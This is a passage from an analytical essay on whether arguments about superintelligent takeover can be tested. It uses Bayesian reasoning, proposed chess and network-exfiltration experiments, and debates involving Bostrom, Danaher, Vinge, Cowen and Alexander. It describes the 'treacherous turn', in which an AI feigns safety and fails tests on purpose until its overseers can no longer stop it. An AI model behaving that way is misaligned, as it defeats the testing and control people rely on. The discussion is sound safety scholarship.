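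Some good theories were unfalsifiable for a long time. For most of the history of atomism, its supporters had to say that atoms were too small for anyone to detect. Norton thinks this was a reasonable concern, but that it would have been "ham-fisted" to put atoms in the same category as the spirits at a séance. Copernicus's followers had a similar difficulty. If the Earth moves around the sun, the nearest stars should seem to shift slightly during the year, but nobody could detect the shift for nearly three centuries, until astronomers measured it in 1838.

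These examples show that a claim can be true before anyone can test it. But Norton describes early atomism as plausible speculation without significant evidence, which would have been a poor reason to be nearly certain of it. Even if the claim that a superintelligence would win is respectable, a defender who is nearly certain of it needs strong evidence.

Defenders also say that their case is stronger because it does not depend on a single route. If one route is closed, they can reasonably point to another, just as an engineer can keep finding new ways an aeroplane might crash. This becomes an evasion only if closing routes does not lower their estimate of the chance that at least one will work. In the earlier example, ten independent routes each had a 20 per cent chance of being workable, which gave an 89 per cent chance that at least one would work. That chance would fall to 87 per cent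 if experts closed one route, 67 per cent if they closed five and 20 per cent if they closed nine. A defender who still says 89 per cent after nine closures is either counting on routes that are not on the list or ignoring the experts.

Another reply concerns the critic's own claim that no plan would let a superintelligence win. One successful takeover would refute this claim and prove the opposite, that some plan would work, but no number of failed plans could do the reverse. The critic's claim is therefore more falsifiable, but that does not make it more likely to be true. A single rock would refute a sailor's claim that there are no rocks ahead, yet the sailor may still be wrong. Until some AI makes a serious attempt, both sides may expect to see much the same events. Their disagreement then comes from what they believed beforehand, and neither side can complain that only the other's claim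 is untestable.

Still, a person who understands a subject well enough to predict how something will end can usually predict something about the middle. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky next month. Radioactive decay is one exception. Nobody can say when an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is about one in a billion billion. But physicists know the half-life because they have observed vast numbers of similar atoms. People who predict the result of a conflict with a superintelligence have never observed one, so it is fair to ask them for other predictions that follow from their view.

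### How much a failed story should matter

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for adjusting a probability given new evidence, shows why a defender's confidence should not stay fixed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a superintelligence could win. Human authors then send a batch of takeover plans to a panel of experts, who look for fatal flaws. If a superintelligence could win, there is a 60 per cent chance that at least one plan survives the review. If it could not, the chance is 20 per cent, because experts sometimes miss a flaw.

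It helps to imagine 1,000 worlds in which the experts carry out this review:

| | At least one plan survives | Every plan fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence could win | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| A superintelligence could not win | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

At least one plan survives in 400 worlds, and a superintelligence could win in 300 of these. A surviving plan should therefore raise the person's belief that a superintelligence could win from 50 to 75 per cent. Every plan fails in the other 600 worlds, and a superintelligence could win in 200 of them, so the failure of every plan should lower the belief to 33 per cent.

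The two changes have to balance. Before the review, the person has a 40 per cent chance of ending up at 75 per cent confidence and a 60 per cent chance of ending at 33 per cent, which averages 50 per cent. If a good story would raise someone's belief, the failure of every story has to lower it. Someone who expects to become more confident whatever the experts find should already be more confident.

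The authorship argument is a reason to think that human plans might all fail even if a superintelligence could win, so the 60 per cent in this calculation should be lower. Suppose it were 30 per cent. A surviving plan would then raise the belief only to 60 per cent, and the failure of every plan would lower it only to 47 per cent. At 20 per cent, a plan would be just as likely to survive whether or not a superintelligence could win, and the belief would stay at 50 per cent whatever happened. If the defender uses the authorship argument to dismiss failed plans completely, then successful plans can't support the claim either.

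A survivor and a failed batch do not have to change the belief by the same amount. Working takeover plans may be so hard to write that a batch produces a survivor only 10 per cent of the time even if a superintelligence could win, and 1 per cent of the time if it could not. A survivor would then raise the belief from 50 to 91 per cent, while a failed batch would lower it only to 48. A defender who thinks like this can honestly say that each failure changes little, but after ten failed batches the belief should be down to about 28 per cent. That figure assumes that the batches are independent. If the same few people wrote all ten, they probably overlooked the same things each time, and the later failures should count for less.

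So the defender at the start of this section could give all ten specialists the same answer and still be reasoning well, if they became a little less confident each time. Critics can check this by asking the defender how confident they are, as a percentage, before and after each objection.

Yudkowsky and Soares might say that failed stories cannot hurt their case because they never based it on a story. That may be true of their own beliefs, but they wrote the story about Sable partly because stories persuade people. If Sable's success made the danger seem more likely to a reader, a serious flaw in Sable's plan should make it seem less likely again. titotal's investigation of nanotechnology should have had a similar effect on anyone who worried about superintelligence mainly because of the nanotechnology plan.

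### Predictions people could write down now

Researchers could test the claim about authorship by asking weaker players to predict how stronger ones will play. In chess, they could ask club players and grandmasters to predict the same games, in which an odds engine starts without its queen. Before each game, each of them would write down who will win, roughly how, and the sequence of moves that will decide it. A judge who has not seen the predictions would then describe the finished game, and the researchers would compare that description with the predictions. The missing queen makes the result uncertain, so predicting the winner would take some judgement.

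If the authorship argument is right, the club players should be much better at naming the winner than at foreseeing the decisive moves, and they should foresee fewer of those moves than the grandmasters do. If they foresaw as many as the grandmasters, that would be evidence against the argument, at least for chess.

Nobody seems to have published quite this experiment. The networks that picked Stockfish's top move about 63 per cent of the time were given the current position at every move, so they did not have to predict a whole game in advance. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas solved puzzles and did not try to predict its play.

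A version with AI models would be closer to a takeover. Researchers could build a copy of a company's computer network, hide a file in it, and ask a weaker model to list ten ways of stealing the file. Human security engineers could write lists too. A stronger model would then try to steal it without seeing any of the lists. If it succeeded, the researchers could ask four questions:

- Was the method on a list?
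- Would the weaker model have found the method with more time or more attempts?
- Does the weaker model recognise that the method would work when it reads the plan without knowing the result?
- Did the stronger model succeed at least as often as the best method on the lists would have?

The first three answers would show whether the method was overlooked, hard to find or unrecognisable. The last would test the lower-bound reading. Researchers could repeat the experiment with stronger and stronger attackers to see how the answers change as the gap in ability grows. If the authorship argument is right, the lists should contain a shrinking share of the successful methods. If the share stayed the same across a wide range of gaps, the argument's defenders ought to become less confident in it. AI companies already run security tests of this general kind, so they could collect sealed predictions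 first with little extra effort.

None of these contests would include a superintelligence, and the trend might change beyond the strongest model that anyone could test. People accept a similar extrapolation about nuclear war. They can be fairly confident about much of what a war with thousands of nuclear weapons would do, based on tests of single weapons, because they understand how the damage from separate explosions adds up. Nobody understands intelligence that well, so a trend across several models would be much weaker evidence.

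Researchers could also replace the invented 60 and 20 per cent with measured figures. Experts would judge written plans for breaking into real buildings or computer networks, and professional testers would then try each plan with the owners' permission. The results would show how often experts approve plans that fail and reject plans that work. Takeover plans are much larger and stranger than break-in plans, but a panel that could not judge break-in plans should not be trusted to judge takeover plans.

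To test the claim about hostility, the two sides would have to follow Popper's rule and agree beforehand on what would count for or against it. Before a company releases its next model, they could write down which behaviour would count as alien, which as human, and how often each would have to appear. They would also have to allow for models that behave well because they detect that they are being tested. Yudkowsky and Soares and their critics did none of this before Grok called itself MechaHitler, so each side could describe the episode afterwards to suit its own theory.

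## Whether ignorance of superhuman plans undermines other predictions

People who warn about superintelligence say its best plan might be one no human would think of, because it would think so much better than we do. But the same difference could also keep us from predicting other things about it, including whether it would want to take control. Philosophers of religion have argued for decades about a similar problem, in which the superior mind is God's.

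### Suffering with no visible purpose

The problem of evil is a well-known argument against the existence of God. It holds that a God who knows everything, can do anything and is perfectly good would allow suffering only for a good reason, such as a greater benefit that is impossible without it. The philosopher William Rowe described a fawn that burns to death in a forest fire. However hard people think about it, they can't find any greater good that required the fawn to suffer. Rowe concluded that there probably isn't one, and that this is evidence that there is no God.

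Sceptical theism is the view that humans cannot conclude that an evil is pointless just because it seems so, since God may have reasons they cannot understand. Timothy Perrine, in *Skeptical Theism*, credits a 1984 paper by Stephen Wykstra with bringing the idea back into philosophy. Wykstra called inferring "there is no reason" from "we see no reason" a "noseeum" inference, after a biting insect that is usually too small to see. He compared humans to a baby, who cannot judge its parents' plans for its life.

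Sceptical theists accept some inferences of this kind. Roughly, they think that failing to see something is good evidence of its absence only if you would probably have seen it if it were there. Perrine's example is a doctor who drops a needle, looks it over and announces that it is free of bacteria. The needle would have looked the same with bacteria on it, so the doctor has no reason to believe this. But the doctor could look around the room and conclude that there is no dog in it.

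Michael Bergmann argues that people have no good reason to think the goods they know about are representative of all the goods there are. He leaves open whether they are, because he thinks nobody is in a position to tell. Similarly, a gardener who has grown only habaneros should not conclude that no hot pepper flowers in early spring.

Critics reply that it is hard to keep this kind of doubt from spreading to other beliefs. Suppose a believer finds a badly injured child tied to a tree. For all the believer knows, the child's suffering serves some greater good, so it is unclear why the believer should help. Many believers also think they know about the afterlife only because God has revealed it. But if God can have unknown reasons for letting a fawn burn, God might also have unknown reasons for lying. Some sceptical theists answer that believers should help the child because God has commanded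 people to prevent suffering, but this reply works only if believers can trust the command.

### Danaher on the treacherous turn

John Danaher, then a law lecturer in Galway, argues in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) that Bostrom makes a parallel move in *Superintelligence*. Danaher is sympathetic to warnings about AI and says he wants to "debug" Bostrom's reasoning. He grants many of Bostrom's claims and concentrates on Bostrom's answer to the objection that an AI's makers could test it before releasing it. They could keep it in a "box", a sealed environment that simulates the real world, and let it out only after it had behaved well in many trials.

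Bostrom answers that the AI might make a "treacherous turn". An AI with unfriendly goals would have good reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it. It might also hide its abilities by failing the harder tests on purpose. It might even encourage its makers to destroy it, because it expects them to build a successor with similar goals. Its good behaviour in the box therefore doesn't show that it is safe. In both debates, one side infers how things are from how they seem, and the other objects that the inference is unreliable because of the gap between human minds and a superior one.

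Danaher thinks Bostrom's answer has a cost. If an AI could hide its intelligence this well, people should be deeply suspicious of every AI, including those that already exist. He suggested that IBM's Watson, a program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, might be biding its time. He sees two ways to respond:

- The suspicion is absurd, so people should revise or drop the idea of a treacherous turn and go on testing AIs cautiously. Danaher compares the idea to David Hume's point that past sunrises do not prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which people rightly ignore in daily life.
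- The suspicion is justified, so people should be far more worried than Bostrom is. They should shut down all AI research and hope that no existing AI has already begun to deceive them.

Danaher takes neither side, but asks people on both to decide how much weight a scenario deserves merely for being possible. In a later summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he admitted that he had gone too far about existing systems. Kaj Sotala had objected that engineers know enough about how those systems work to be confident that none of them is plotting. Danaher still thought that people trying to build a superintelligence could easily miss the moment when it began to deceive them, because they would not know what to look for.

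The comparison with Hume is unfair to Bostrom, because the sun has nothing to gain by rising on time. A better comparison is a new employee on probation. Employers know that a lazy person may work hard during a three-month probation, so they treat good work in that period as only moderate evidence of a good employee.

The rule about the needle also suggests how much to trust a test. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a safe one always passes. If an unsafe AI is too simple to hide its goals and passes 10 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the AI is unsafe from 50 to about 9 per cent. If an unsafe AI is clever enough to pass 90 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 47 per cent. People can therefore trust tests of simple AIs while distrusting the same tests of very capable ones, without accepting either of Danaher's extreme conclusions.

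### From hidden motives to unwritten plans

Danaher's paper is about whether good behaviour shows that an AI is safe, not whether a superintelligence might have a winning plan that no human has written. Applying his comparison to unwritten plans goes beyond the paper, but in one respect the comparison fits them better, because "We have looked for a winning plan and found none, so there is none" has exactly the form of a noseeum inference. If a winning plan existed but was hard to find, people would probably not have found it, so their failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists. The plans in takeover stories are also a poor sample of all possible plans, because authors chose ones that readers could follow.

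But blocking an inference leaves the question open. A sceptical theist who believes in God can answer it another way, because a perfectly good and all-powerful God must have had a reason to let the fawn suffer, even if nobody can see it. Nothing similar guarantees that a superintelligence has a winning plan, because it would not be all-powerful. People who say it has one need a separate argument, such as the inference from great skill to victory.

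The extension also fails because people are ignorant of hidden motives and unwritten plans for different reasons. In a treacherous turn, the AI produces the misleading evidence by choosing how to behave in tests. When engineers study whether a chip factory could run without people, no superintelligence is tampering with their results. Ordinary research can therefore reduce people's ignorance about plans, even if ordinary testing would not reveal an AI's motives. Researchers can also learn something about strong planners by studying weaker ones, which theologians cannot do with God.

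### Unknown reasons to cooperate

A critic can use the same ignorance against the warning. If a superintelligence could have plans that nobody has thought of, it could also have equally unforeseen reasons to cooperate with people. A second AI might offer a defence as far beyond human authors as the first AI's attack. A superintelligence might also prevent wars or cure diseases by methods no one can yet describe. Someone who relies on the authorship argument can't dismiss these possibilities by asking the critic for details.

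Danaher's argument also makes the benefits doubtful. Patients cured by an AI would know they felt better, but he points out that an AI that helps people at first may still harm them in the long run. If people can't understand its long-term plans, they can't be sure it is doing more good than harm.

The doubt could even undermine the reasons for expecting a takeover. Danaher cites the philosopher Lovering, who argues that sceptical theism destroys the case for God along with the case against. Every argument for God's existence relies on some claim about what God would do, and sceptical theists say that people can't know this. Bostrom's warning similarly relies on the claim that a superintelligence would try to acquire resources. If its reasons are beyond human understanding, it is unclear how Bostrom can know that.

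However, these unknowns do not simply cancel out. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can be glad that her surgeon knows techniques she has never heard of, because she knows the surgeon wants her to recover. If the surgeon wanted her dead, the same techniques would be bad news. If she had no idea what the surgeon wanted, she could infer nothing about her chances from them.

In the same way, a superintelligence's unknown plans are a reason for fear only if people already have some reason to expect its goals to conflict with theirs. People could be hopeful about those plans if its goals were friendly. So the most important question is how much people can predict about its goals.

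### What Vinge's critics thought they could predict

In 1998, Robin Hanson invited 34 people to contribute comments to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and 13 did. Vinge noticed that they most often criticized his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

Bostrom was one of these critics, sixteen years before he published *Superintelligence*. He objected that Vinge's claim was very strong, since it meant that people not only lack knowledge of the world after the singularity but could never have any. If they believed this, they would have no reason to try to make things go well, because they could not tell what effect their actions would have. Bostrom thought people could make several predictions, which Yampolskiy quotes at length:

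- A superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.
- If there were several competing agents, economics would predict some of their behaviour.
- The values of the people who built the superintelligence would largely determine what it did with the world.

The prediction about space relies on resources being generally useful. This is mainly a fact about matter and energy, so people can know it without following the AI's thoughts, which is a good answer to an objection like Lovering's. But they can't infer from it how much the AI would want. An AI whose goal was to keep one greenhouse at 20 degrees might need very little.

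The prediction about economics is more favorable to humans. Competing AIs might trade with humans as long as humans had something the AIs wanted. But an AI that could easily take what it wanted would have less reason to trade.

Bostrom predicted in 1998 that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. He thought a superintelligence could have the sole goal of turning the universe into park benches, but found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one like that. The difficulty of avoiding such mistakes was a central theme of his 2014 book. People who expect the creators to fail can't use the 1998 prediction, and they know less about the AI's goals than people who expect success.

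Michael Nielsen, another of the critics, pointed out that a prediction can be useful without being certain. Nobody knew for sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the 1996 American presidential election, but people could reasonably think it very likely. Nielsen suggested starting with what the laws of physics exclude, such as signals that travel faster than light. He added that people can discover new limits without discovering new physics. In 1982, two groups of researchers used facts that physicists had known since the 1920s to prove that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state.

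Physical laws are probably the safest basis for predictions about a superintelligence. They limit both its attacks and the defences a friendly AI could offer, but people have to separate proven limits from ones they only suspect. Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could say about future politics and economies, which a takeover would have to overcome.

Nielsen doubted that a superintelligence would necessarily dominate people, and noted that humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be the Earth's dominant species. In his replies to critics, Vinge agreed that humans and superhuman minds might coexist. He suggested that the best superhuman minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could process information faster, but warned that "second and third rate superhumans" might be left behind on Earth.

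Vinge also weakened his main claim, saying that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", although his intuition still favoured the stronger version. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found it hard to object much to the new wording. In the same discussion, Hal Finney (1998) suggested that even if people were like ants to superhuman minds, they might predict some of those minds' behaviour, as ants can predict some of ours. But an ant that correctly expected people to protect their food would still not foresee that they would use insecticide.

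### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's starship

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen writes that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do to the world. He thinks the right response to predictions of disaster is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. He also warns that long arguments about the future tend to make people pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how it would hold together, and this is a good reason to distrust a vivid takeover story.

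Cowen nevertheless concludes that people should "take the plunge" and develop AI. Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that this conclusion doesn't follow from ignorance. He imagines astronomers seeing a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what was about to happen, but that would not be a reason to relax.

Alexander considers three defenses of Cowen's argument. One is that humanity has survived all of its major inventions, about a hundred so far. Alexander answers that more intelligent species of early humans have repeatedly replaced their predecessors, which suggests the opposite. Neither comparison settles the matter without an argument that it is the right one. The record of inventions is also biased, because people can only observe a history in which humanity survived.

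Another defence is to list a hundred possible futures and give extinction one chance in a hundred. Alexander points out that the aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders who want to buy uranium, and that a person could make the danger seem smaller by thinking of more stories. The remaining defence is to treat the probability of a danger as zero until someone proves the danger is real. Alexander compares this to early claims that the new coronavirus did not spread between people, made before anyone had studied the question.

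Alexander is right about the fallacy, but Cowen also anticipates the question of whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He replies that the world is leaving its long period of stability anyway, so staying on the ground is not an option, and people might as well get some benefit from the journey. He supports work on making AI safer and has funded some of it. But even if people cannot avoid AI, they can still ask for safety inspections or slower development. Cowen's reply supports rapid development only if he can predict that the alternatives would be worse.

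Cowen does make such predictions. He expects the good from AI to "considerably outweigh the bad" and sees no prospect of international cooperation to slow it down. These may be reasonable judgements, but a radical agnostic has no basis for making them. The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes a more cautious statement, that he has "never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world". That is consistent with thinking there is a serious chance it will.

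Alexander thought at length about whether AI will cause human extinction, and on that basis estimated the chance at 33 per cent. He suggests that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50 per cent chance. This rule can't apply to every statement about AI at once. A superintelligence might take control and kill everyone, take control and keep people alive, or never take control. If each of these had a 50 per cent chance, the total would be 150 per cent. People need to know something about these outcomes to divide the probability among them.

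### Two people who admit they may be wrong

Suppose one person thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that a superintelligence would take control of the world, and another thinks the chance is 2 per cent. Both then accept that there is a 40 per cent chance that their reasoning about such a mind is worthless, in which case each would put the chance of takeover at 50 per cent.

The first person's estimate should drop to 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 50 = 77 per cent, and the second person's should rise to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 50 = about 21 per cent. Admitting ignorance makes both people less confident and brings their estimates closer together, but it doesn't show which of them was nearer the truth.

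The result also depends on the figure they fall back on. If they used 10 per cent instead of 50, their estimates would be 61 and about 5 per cent. The second person would still be fairly confident that no takeover would happen, but would need a reason other than ignorance for choosing 10.

Not knowing a superintelligence's plans is therefore no reason to be confident of either disaster or safety. Anyone who wants to be more certain has to rely on things people can find out, such as what goals AIs acquire in training or how long an AI could run without human help.
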